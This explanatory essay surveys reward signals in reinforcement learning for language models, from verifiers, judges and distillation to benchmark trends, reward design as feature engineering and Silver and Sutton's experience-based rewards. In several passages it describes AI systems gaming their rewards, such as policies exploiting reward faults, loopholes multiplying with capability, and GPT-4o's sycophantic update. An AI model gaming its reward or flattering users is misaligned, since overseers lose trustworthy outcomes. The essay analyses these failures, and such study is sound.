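If this reply is right, the base model matters more, because a weak signal can select an existing skill far more easily than it can build a new one. It would also explain why the low information content of rewards has mattered less so far than you would expect from Ord's ratios. A richer signal could still help a great deal with skills the base model lacks.

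### Feedback with more information

A judge's score from 1 to 10 carries at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, of information. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) compares this with written feedback. A 1,024-token comment, drawn from a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, could carry up to 17.2 bits per token, or about 17,600 bits in total.

That limit includes every possible string of tokens, most of which are gibberish. At Ord's 3 bits per token, the comment would carry about 3,000 bits, still roughly 900 times as much as the score. A comment can also identify the error, such as dividing by the wrong total in the third step, whereas a score of 4 indicates only that something is wrong.

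*LLM-as-a-Coach* points out that a model can also keep learning from comments once every response earns the top score, because the judge may still be able to describe differences between the responses. But detailed feedback can be wrong, and a mistaken judge can mislead the model in more ways with a comment than with a score.

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher, and provides a signal at every token. In one version, the student writes a response, and the teacher computes the probability it would have given each possible token at each point. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. If the teacher gives a token 90% and the student gives it 30%, training raises the student's probability, whether or not the final answer was right. A response of 10,000 tokens therefore yields 10,000 corrections, whereas a verifier would give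 it one score.

DeepSeek used this method to combine V4's specialist models into one. As the experiments on coverage showed, imitating a stronger model can also teach a student solutions it almost never finds alone. But distillation needs a teacher that already has the skill, and DeepSeek had trained its teachers with reinforcement learning. Distillation therefore spreads gains with little compute but doesn't remove the limits on producing them.

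A more informative training signal can also do more damage. Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B to imitate 40,000 mathematical solutions written by a larger Qwen model. The Qwen student improved on some tests of knowledge and planning but got worse in many other areas. The Gemma student got worse in every area outside mathematics, probably because the solutions were less like its own writing. Reinforcement learning on mathematics also caused losses, but more selective ones.

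### Are good training tasks running short?

A verifier is only one part of a usable task. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, listed three requirements in a November 2025 post that the software developer Simon Willison quotes on his blog. The model must be able to start over, make many attempts efficiently, and receive an automatic reward for each one.

The second requirement gets harder to meet as tasks get longer. One pass over 1,000 tasks with 64 rollouts each takes 640 million tokens if each rollout has 10,000 tokens, and 64 billion if each has a million. In either case, pass-or-fail rewards yield at most 64,000 bits. The compute needed to run long tasks can therefore limit training even when the verifier is perfect.

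Unreliable websites and services add to this problem. Ding and Wang give the example of an agent that has to find a supplier, compare offers, ask about changes, negotiate, pay and confirm delivery. If the website or service behind each step works 90% of the time, all six steps work only 53% of the time. At 80%, the figure is 26%.

In training, such failures would act like a verifier that rejects good work. If bad work never passed, the 53% environment would have a Youden's J of at most 0.53, and learning would slow even if the scoring code had no faults. This example assumes that failures are independent. Retries would reduce the problem.

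Ding and Wang argue that reliable environments are a limit on gains separate from compute, and that real commercial platforms are among the best places to train. They support this mainly with argument and propose experiments that could refute it. Their employer, Alibaba, runs such platforms.

Developers can produce environments faster than they can check them, as Anthropic found before it froze its own environments in April 2026. The shortage is therefore probably of tested environments, not all environments. This also makes it harder to tell whether tasks or rewards are limiting gains, because an environment often fails its test when its reward can be hacked.

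A large supply of one type of task may not improve a model's performance on other types. Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model's score rose while the other's fell. On a planning task called BoxNet, for example, Qwen's success rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9% while Gemma's fell. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming but not its general performance.

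The researchers explain this by how the model chooses strategies. Training makes the model more likely to use strategies that worked on the training problems, both on those problems and on others it treats as similar. If a new problem needs the same strategy, the model improves. If it learned from mathematics to look for a neat reduction and the new problem needs an exhaustive search, it may get worse. The researchers' proof assumes a simplified setting with a fixed set of strategies, but their explanation fits the mixed results.

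So developers need variety as well as volume in their training tasks. NVIDIA likewise found that training in one environment caused regressions in others. But mixing tasks doesn't have to disrupt training. When Khatri and colleagues trained one model on mathematics and code together, its progress on each followed a smooth, predictable curve.

### Was reinforcement learning about to become too expensive?

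*How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, October 2025) predicted that gains from scaling up reinforcement learning would soon require too much compute. Ord started from two charts that OpenAI had published for o1. Using 100 times as much compute to answer questions raised accuracy on the AIME from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute.

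Results for o3 roughly fitted this estimate, rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase. Developers could afford such increases because they had started from almost nothing. If reinforcement learning costs a hundredth as much as pretraining, multiplying it by ten adds only 9% to the total cost. Once it costs as much as pretraining, multiplying it by ten makes the total 5.5 times as large. Ord expected perhaps one more cheap tenfold increase after GPT-5. He thought progress after that would have to come mainly from letting models reason for longer, which raises the cost of every use.

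Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fast and that the data on scaling reinforcement learning are thin. Ord's main evidence is a few charts from one company, OpenAI, which had removed the numbers from the compute axes of the first two. Khatri and colleagues also show that the slope and the ceiling both vary between training recipes, so the slope for o1 and o3 may not apply to later models.

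The low information content of rewards also doesn't explain a shallow slope by itself. If reinforcement learning always gave 10,000 times less information per unit of compute than pretraining, its curve would start later on a logarithmic chart but climb just as steeply. The curve would be shallower only if the information per unit of compute kept falling during training, which could happen if the model's responses get longer while each still earns one score.

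### What frontier benchmarks can show

Scores have risen quickly since then. The best model solved about 5% of Tier 4 of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's hardest set of mathematics problems, when the set appeared in July 2025. In September 2026, the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported a score of 97.6% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Between the two results, Epoch AI corrected the set and reduced it from 50 problems to 43, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the corrections can't account for most of the rise.

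The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3 tests models in unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. The best frontier model scored 0.5% in March 2026, according to the foundation. In September, it reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra with its standard software, which is the figure comparable with the March score. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, slightly above the trend of 14 points a year that Epoch AI reports for the period since September 2024.

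None of these measures isolates the effect of post-training. The newer models may have better base models, more reasoning time and better tools as well as better rewards. The software around a model can also affect its score. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing long contexts, 37 points more than it scored with different software on the same day, without any further training.

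The results count against the idea that limits on reinforcement learning would quickly slow overall frontier progress. But they don't refute Ord, who expected models to keep improving by using more tokens per answer. To test his claim, developers would have to publish scores from before and after reinforcement learning with the number of reasoning tokens held constant, along with the compute that each stage used.

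### Is progress fastest where rewards are verifiable?

In an April 2026 post, Karpathy contrasted two OpenAI products. ChatGPT's voice mode could still fail at very simple questions, while the company's best coding agent could work for an hour and restructure a whole program. Karpathy gave two reasons for the dramatic progress in areas such as coding. These areas have explicit, verifiable rewards, such as whether unit tests pass, whereas writing is much harder to judge. They are also worth more to business customers, so more of the staff work on improving them.

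The first reason fits much of the evidence on rewards. Checkers for code and mathematics allow long training with fewer opportunities for reward hacking, and judges of open-ended work have made some training runs collapse. But the second reason could produce the same pattern even if the rewards did not differ. Developers put staff and money where they expect to earn the most, and those areas then get more tasks, more compute and more careful testing.

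The two products are also a poor comparison because the gap between them reflects more than the training reward. Willison points out that the voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model from the time of GPT-4o, and it has to answer at once, while the coding agent can take an hour.

When work is verifiable, an agent can also check its results and discard failures as it goes, which helps even if it was never trained with verifiable rewards. In March 2026, Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, used a coding agent to speed up Liquid, the company's template software. The agent ran around 120 experiments and could check each change against 974 unit tests and a speed benchmark. The final version was 53% faster at its main job.

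Measurement may also exaggerate the difference. An improvement in code raises the share of tests passed, but judges might miss an equal improvement in essays or disagree about it. Ord adds that the impressive gains from reinforcement learning have come on the topics that laboratories chose to train on, which makes it hard to tell whether those topics were easier to improve or got more attention.

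If verifiable rewards themselves speed up progress, better rewards for unverifiable work should speed up progress there too, even without more staff, data or compute. The gains from rubrics in medical advice and fiction suggest this, since some of those experiments changed only how the judge scored responses. But these experiments used models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and nobody has published the same comparison for a frontier model.

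## Is reward design the new feature engineering?

Reward design is like feature engineering in the parts of a reward that help a model learn faster, but not in the parts that define what it should learn. Before 2012, computer vision experts designed features by hand, choosing which measurements their programs took from an image. Networks that learned their own features then replaced most of that work. Language models can already write and test reward functions, so some reward design may also be automated. But in the main automated methods of the past three years, people still supply the goal as a metric, a set of answers or a written description.

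### Hand-made features before 2012

A feature is an input variable that a machine-learning model uses to make its predictions. A digital photograph is a grid of numbers, and moving a cat ten pixels to the left changes most of them, although the picture still shows the same cat. Early image classifiers coped badly with this, so researchers designed features that change little when an object moves or the light changes. One of the best known was SIFT, the scale-invariant feature transform, which describes a small patch of an image in four steps:

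- Measure how fast the brightness changes at each pixel, and in which direction.
- Divide the patch into a grid of 4 × 4 cells.
- In each cell, add up the strength of the changes in each of eight directions.
- Rescale the resulting 128 numbers (16 cells times 8 directions) to a standard overall size.

Each step relies on something an expert knew about images. Brightening every pixel by the same amount doesn't change the differences between pixels. Higher contrast multiplies all 128 numbers by the same factor, which the last step removes. If the object moves slightly, most of its edges stay in the same cells.

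The classifier received only a summary of many such descriptors rather than the photograph. Practitioners at the time considered the choice of features the most important factor in a project's success and often spent most of their effort on it. They could reuse a learning algorithm in another field but usually had to design new features.

In 2012, a neural network that used no features of this kind won the ImageNet competition, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton describe the network in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. They trained it on the raw colour values of 1.2 million photographs, and their only preprocessing was to resize and crop each picture and subtract the average value of each pixel. The entry's five best guesses missed the correct label for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for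 the runner-up, which used hand-designed features.

The winning entry averaged seven networks, two of which had also trained on a much larger set of images. A single network trained without the extra images had an error rate of 18.2%, so learned features account for most of the gap. The network's first layer learned filters that respond to edges at particular angles, much like the first step of SIFT. It also learned to detect blobs of colour, which standard SIFT ignores.

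Some human knowledge remained in the design. The network's structure reflected the assumptions that nearby pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. Krizhevsky and colleagues also trained it on shifted and mirrored copies of each photograph, because they knew these changes don't affect what a picture shows. Without the copies, the network overfitted badly, learning details of the training photographs that did not carry over to new ones.

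*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) describes the same pattern in computer vision as in chess, Go and speech recognition. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a system, which helps at first. Progress then levels off, and a more general method that makes better use of growing computing power eventually overtakes their approach. Sutton recommends building in only methods for discovering knowledge, such as search and learning.

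Engineers still design features by hand where data are scarce or where each column of a table is already meaningful. A bank's fraud detector may use the ratio of a payment to the customer's usual payment, because an expert can define this ratio in a minute while a model might need many examples to discover it. Many speech recognisers still convert sound into a chart of frequencies before the network processes it. Language models receive text in tokens that developers define before training.

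### What proponents of the comparison claim

In October 2025, a technology investor who had worked with Google's machine-learning engineers compared reinforcement learning to feature engineering 15 years earlier. Engineers at Google combined columns of data into features for predicting which advertisement to show, and a good feature could bring in tens of millions of dollars or more. Software later took over much of the search for features. The investor argued that people now write reward functions by hand, as they once did features, and that automation could transform this work too, though not soon.

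The investor's example was a robot vacuum cleaner that earns 0.1 points for each new square foot it cleans, loses 5 for hitting a wall, and earns 100 for returning to its dock with a full dustbin. A simple reward like this can easily go wrong. Cleaning a whole 300-square-foot room earns 30 points, while filling the dustbin in one dirty corner and returning to the dock earns more than 100. One bump cancels the reward for cleaning 50 square feet, so the robot may learn to avoid the edges of the room.

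This comparison is one person's impression of two kinds of work, not evidence that they will develop in the same way. But parts of it are easy to support. Reward design relies on trial and error. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) cites figures that 92% of reinforcement-learning practitioners tune rewards by hand and 89% report suboptimal rewards. It cites them in a discussion of robots, so the shares may differ among people who train language models.

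Both kinds of design also depend on the field. SIFT is no use for recognising speech, and unit tests are no use for grading an essay. Masud and colleagues found that even different programming tasks call for different rewards.

Adding features or reward terms can make results worse. Suppose a classifier gives each new example the label of the most similar old one. If two features determine the right label and 98 others are irrelevant, the irrelevant ones dominate the measure of similarity and the classifier does little better than guessing. Extra reward terms can likewise outweigh the useful ones.

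Reward functions are more brittle than features, however. A feature that is misleading for 1% of photographs usually lowers accuracy by about 1% at most, because the photographs don't change in response to the fault. Training a policy changes its outputs to exploit faults in the reward function, and in the trigger-word experiment this made a rare fault common enough to ruin the policy. The closest parallel in feature engineering is spam filtering, where senders misspell words to get past the filter.

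### Do features and rewards limit a model in the same way?

A classifier can't recover information that its features discard. If two photographs x₁ and x₂ produce the same features, f(x₁) = f(x₂), any classifier that uses only f must give them the same label. For example, a ripe red apple and an unripe green one can look identical in greyscale. If the two kinds are equally common and differ only in colour, a classifier based on greyscale features will be right half the time, however many labelled apples it trains on.

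A reward function can also erase the distinction between two responses to a prompt. If both earn the same reward, r(y₁) = r(y₂), the reward provides no basis for favoring either in training. But the policy still has all the information it needs to tell them apart, and it may already be more likely to produce the better one.

Suppose a base model adds helpful comments to 80% of its working programs, and the reward checks only whether programs work. Ideal training doesn't change the relative probabilities of equally rewarded responses, so the model writes working programs more often and still comments 80% of them. In this sense, a missing reward term is less restrictive than a missing feature, because pretraining can supply what the reward leaves out.

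This protection is unreliable because real training only approximates the ideal. An unrewarded quality can get worse by accident or because it conflicts with a rewarded one, as probably happened when DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed languages.

The larger difference is in what more data can do. Learned features could replace hand-made descriptors such as SIFT in 2012 because the training set already specified the goal. People had labelled every photograph in ImageNet, and the network only had to find features that predicted those labels.

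The reward in reinforcement learning plays the role that labels play in supervised learning. More rollouts give a more precise estimate of which responses earn a high reward, but no information about whether the designers would approve of them. If the reward comes from unit tests that don't measure readability, the scores from a million rollouts contain no more information about readability than the scores from a thousand. People can add that information by comparing responses, but then they are supplying more labels. Aouad and colleagues showed that the possible gain from such comparisons rises very slowly with the number of comparisons.

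Rewards for language models have also developed in the opposite order from features, with learned rewards first and hand-written rules later, partly because a policy can exploit a learned reward. Learned features in image recognition did not have this problem because the images were not optimized to fool the network.

### Terms that speed learning and terms that state the goal

A reward can define the goal or give advice about how to reach it. In chess, a programmer might give a learning program 1 point for winning, which is the goal, and 0.09 for capturing a queen, which provides feedback long before the game ends. The points for the queen are advice about how to win, and that advice is wrong whenever a player should sacrifice a queen.

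In Sutton's account, researchers discarded only human advice about how to reach a goal. Better search and self-play replaced expert advice about good moves in chess and Go, but the programs still needed a rule for deciding who had won. *The Bitter Lesson* is therefore a good argument against relying on reward terms that contain advice, but it gives little reason to expect that computing power will remove the need to state a goal.

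*Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (2010) formally separates the designer's reward function, which measures what the designer wants, from the agent's, which the agent tries to maximise. The best reward function for the agent is the one that leads it to score highest on the designer's. The two can differ because agents have limitations. For instance, an agent that plans only three steps ahead can't see a prize ten steps away, so a bonus for exploring may help it score higher on the designer's function. The method adjusts the agent's reward automatically while the agent is acting, but the designer's reward remains the standard.

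A developer can tell which role a reward term plays by asking whether removing it would change the best possible policy. If not, the term only affects learning. The shaping theorem identifies terms whose removal never changes the best policy, but for many others the answer depends on the task. The table applies this test to terms from earlier sections.

| Reward term | Main job | What an automatic search could do with it |
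|---|---|---|
| Partial credit for intermediate results | Speeds learning | Find or replace it, if final answers can be checked |
| Points for several lines of reasoning | Speeds learning | Find it, as one search did |
| Passing unit tests | States part of the goal | Use it to rank other terms |
| Consistent language in DeepSeek-R1 | States part of the goal | Drop it, if accuracy alone ranks the candidates |
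| Penalty for unrequested side effects | States part of the goal | Drop it, if task success alone ranks the candidates |
| Penalty for long responses | Either | Depends on whether users want short responses |

DeepSeek's language reward made the reasoning more readable but slightly reduced accuracy. An automated search can optimise such a trade-off only if someone has specified that both readability and accuracy matter.

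### Rewards that language models write

Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, write the problem of finding the best reward r* as

r* = argmax F(L(r))

L(r) is the agent trained with reward r, and F is a fitness function that measures how well that agent performs. A computer can search over r by training an agent with each candidate reward and comparing their scores on F, but someone still has to choose F.

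Eureka, an NVIDIA system from 2023, made this approach well known. It gave GPT-4 the source code of a simulated environment and asked it to write reward functions as code. It then trained an agent with each function and gave GPT-4 a summary of the results, including how each part of the reward had changed during training. GPT-4 used this summary to improve the best candidates. Cardenoso and Caarls report that Eureka's rewards outperformed those of human experts on most of its tasks. But Eureka ranked the candidates with a metric that people had defined for each task.

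The same division of labour appears in the 2026 search by Ahmadi and colleagues for rewards that improve reasoning. A language model wrote the candidates, but the researchers ranked them on a test with known answers. They also locked the three basic rewards, so the software rejected any candidate that redefined one. Those basic rewards reflect several human decisions. For instance, an exactly correct number earned 3 points and a number within 10% of it earned 0.9, although a mathematics teacher might give no credit for a near miss.

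The search took about 40 hours on one consumer graphics card, so such automation can save a lot of human effort when the model is small. It was less successful at learning what makes a good reward, since the candidates' average F1 rose by only 0.036 over the five rounds, far less than the gap between the average candidate and the best one. Testing many candidates seems to have mattered more than improving the average one.

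Automated feature selection can miss features that are useful only in combination, and the reward search probably has the same weakness. If a lamp is on when exactly one of two switches is up, neither switch alone predicts anything about the lamp, but together they predict it perfectly. A program that tests features one at a time will discard both. The reward search also screened each candidate separately before combining the best ones, so it could miss a reward term such as a bonus for longer reasoning, which causes padding by itself but helps when combined with a penalty for repetition.

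Cardenoso and Caarls built LEARN-Opt, a system that starts from a written description of a machine and its task. Language models use the description to write both the reward functions and the metrics that rank them. On control tasks, LEARN-Opt matched or beat Eureka with less information from people. However, the average candidate reward function failed, and the method needed several runs to find good ones.

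LEARN-Opt removes the need to write a formula for success, but a person still has to describe the task. The language model must then infer whatever the description leaves out. If the description says only that a robot should walk forward quickly, the metrics might not measure how much energy the robot uses or whether it damages its joints. Developers also need an independent measure to check whether the model's metrics have selected a good agent.

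ROOT, from October 2026, tries to capture qualities that are easier to recognise than to define. A four-legged robot that must trot forward could earn a high reward for speed by pulling itself along with its front legs and dragging its back legs. To catch such failures, ROOT renders videos of each trained robot and has a model compare them with the requested behaviour and comment on the results. A language model then uses these comments and a record of earlier experiments to revise the reward.

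Sadikoglu and colleagues compared ROOT with five other methods on seven simulated robot tasks. A video model rated how well the results matched the request, and ROOT averaged 4.14 out of 5, against 3.56 for the next best method. Human raters preferred ROOT's results in 51% to 63% of comparisons, where 50% means no preference. People therefore saw a smaller or less consistent advantage than the video model's ratings might suggest.

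The ratings also disagreed with direct measurements of the robots' movement. On the trotting task, the measurements combined staying upright, speed, foot contacts and smoothness:

| Task and method | Video rating, out of 5 | Measured success |
|---|---|---|
| Trot, Language2Reward | 4.61 | 9.8% |
| Trot, ROOT | 4.67 | 86.8% |
| Crab-like crawl, Text2Reward | 2.72 | 65.2% |
| Crab-like crawl, ROOT | 4.44 | 47.7% |

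On trotting, two policies with almost the same video rating had very different measured success. On crawling, the policy with the lower video rating had higher measured success. Either the video model misses important differences or the measurements reward things that don't affect whether the movement looks right. Choosing between these explanations requires deciding what a good trot or crawl is. The researchers describe the real standard as an implicit human criterion that their search can't evaluate directly.

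A similar change is under way for language-model agents. Daily Dose of DS's *Karpathy's Prediction About RL is Coming True Now!*, a newsletter article that promotes a tool called RULER, claims that "RL reward engineering is now prompt engineering". With RULER, a developer describes good behaviour in plain English, and a language model uses the description to score each rollout. In the article's demonstration, a small model learned to play the puzzle game 2048. The game is an easy way to show how RULER works, but it has a built-in score, so it is a poor test of whether the tool can grade work that is hard to measure.

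If the newsletter's claim is right, developers will spend less time writing code and more time writing criteria. They will still have to decide what the criteria should include, and the rubric experiments showed how much that choice can matter.

### Why reward design could get harder

In his 2014 paper *Reinforcement Learning and the Reward Engineering Principle*, Daniel Dewey argued that as reinforcement-learning systems become more general and act more independently, designing rewards that produce the desired behaviour becomes both more important and more difficult. The paper appeared in *Implementing Selves with Safe Motivational Systems and Self-Improvement*, a collection from an AAAI symposium.

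The same reward function has to rule out more behaviour as a system gains more ways to act. A robot vacuum that earns 100 points for a full dustbin has few ways to get them if it can only drive and suck up dirt. With an arm, it could knock over a plant and collect the soil. If it could also order goods online, it could buy a bag of dust.

The risk of a loophole in the reward function can grow quickly with the number of strategies open to an agent. As a rough calculation, if each strategy has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being a loophole that earns more reward than doing the task as intended, an agent with 100 strategies has about a 10% chance of having at least one. With 10,000 strategies, a loophole is almost certain. Real loopholes are not independent, and an agent also has to find them, but more capable agents are better at that too.

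Dewey's principle and Sutton's lesson mostly concern different parts of a reward, although they seem to predict opposite things about human design. More computing power can reduce the need for advice about how to do a task, but when a system is more general, the statement of its goal has to cover more situations.

The principle is still a prediction. More general models understand ordinary language better, so they may interpret a short instruction more sensibly than an older system interpreted a formula. Developers can also use them as judges, but it is uncertain whether judges will improve fast enough, since a stronger model's mistakes are harder to spot.

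One way to keep up is to let the reward change with the policy. Arbital's *Reward engineering* uses Dewey's term for methods in which one machine-learning system defines the proxy that another optimises. In a generative adversarial network, for example, one network produces images while a second learns to distinguish them from real photographs. The first is rewarded when the second classifies its images as real. As the fakes improve, the second network learns to detect subtler faults, so nobody has to list what makes a photograph look real.

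This is perhaps reward design's closest equivalent to learned features. But it works because millions of real photographs already show what the designers want, and nobody has a comparable collection of excellent research plans for unsolved problems.

*We need a field of Reward Function Design* argues that the researchers working hardest on general reinforcement-learning agents have given little thought to which rewards would make such agents care about human welfare. This concern goes beyond current post-training, and it supports the view that choosing the goal is the part of reward design least likely to be solved without deliberate work.

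### Can the environment supply the reward?

In 2025, Sutton and David Silver of Google DeepMind proposed that future agents should learn mainly from rewards based on the results of their actions. Human judges usually score an action before anyone knows its consequences, so an agent trained on their scores may never discover an idea that the judges underestimate. Rewards based on measured results don't have this limitation.

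Unit tests already work like this to some extent, because running them shows whether a program does what they require. *Experience Is More Than Reward* agrees that the results of experiments, programs and medical treatments can reveal errors that imitation can't. It objects that an account centred on reward leaves out how much people also learn from what others tell them.

Silver and Sutton expect the user to help set the goal, rather than leaving it to the environment alone. In their example, described in *AI has grown beyond human knowledge, says Google's DeepMind unit*, a user asks an agent for help getting fitter, and the reward could combine heart rate, hours of sleep and number of steps. For a user who wants to learn Spanish, the reward could be the result of a Spanish exam.

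Each of these signals is a real measurement, but choosing them is still reward design. If a swimmer replaces an hour in the pool with an hour of walking, their step count rises, but they may not become fitter. An agent that maximises exam results may teach exam technique at the expense of conversation. Taking measurements from the environment instead of a judge removes the judge's errors, but the measurements can still be poor proxies for the goal.

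Silver and Sutton recognise part of this problem. The reply *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) quotes them as saying that a single signal might be enough to produce broad intelligence, because even a simple goal in a complex world can require many skills. They add that pursuing one signal does not seem to give users an AI they can reliably steer towards whatever they want. A grounded signal mostly helps make an agent more capable, which is different from making it better directed.

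Sutton's older reward hypothesis leaves the same gap. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, he proposed in 2004 that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a numerical reward. Even if this is true, it implies only that a suitable reward exists for each goal, not that a sensor measures it or that a designer can find it.

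In Silver and Sutton's two-level solution, the agent maximises a combination of signals from the environment, and user feedback adjusts that combination. In the earlier formula, the combination of signals is r and the user's satisfaction is F. Each level can correct some of the other's faults. If a user likes an exercise plan but their resting heart rate gets worse, the measurement shows the mistake. If the agent exhausts the user by raising their step count, the user can say so.

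But the top level is again a human preference, so it has the weaknesses that GPT-4o's sycophantic update exposed. It also provides little information about goals that take a long time to achieve. A user who rates their fitness once a month gives 12 ratings a year, which may be enough to adjust the weights on three signals but probably not to show that the agent needs a fourth.
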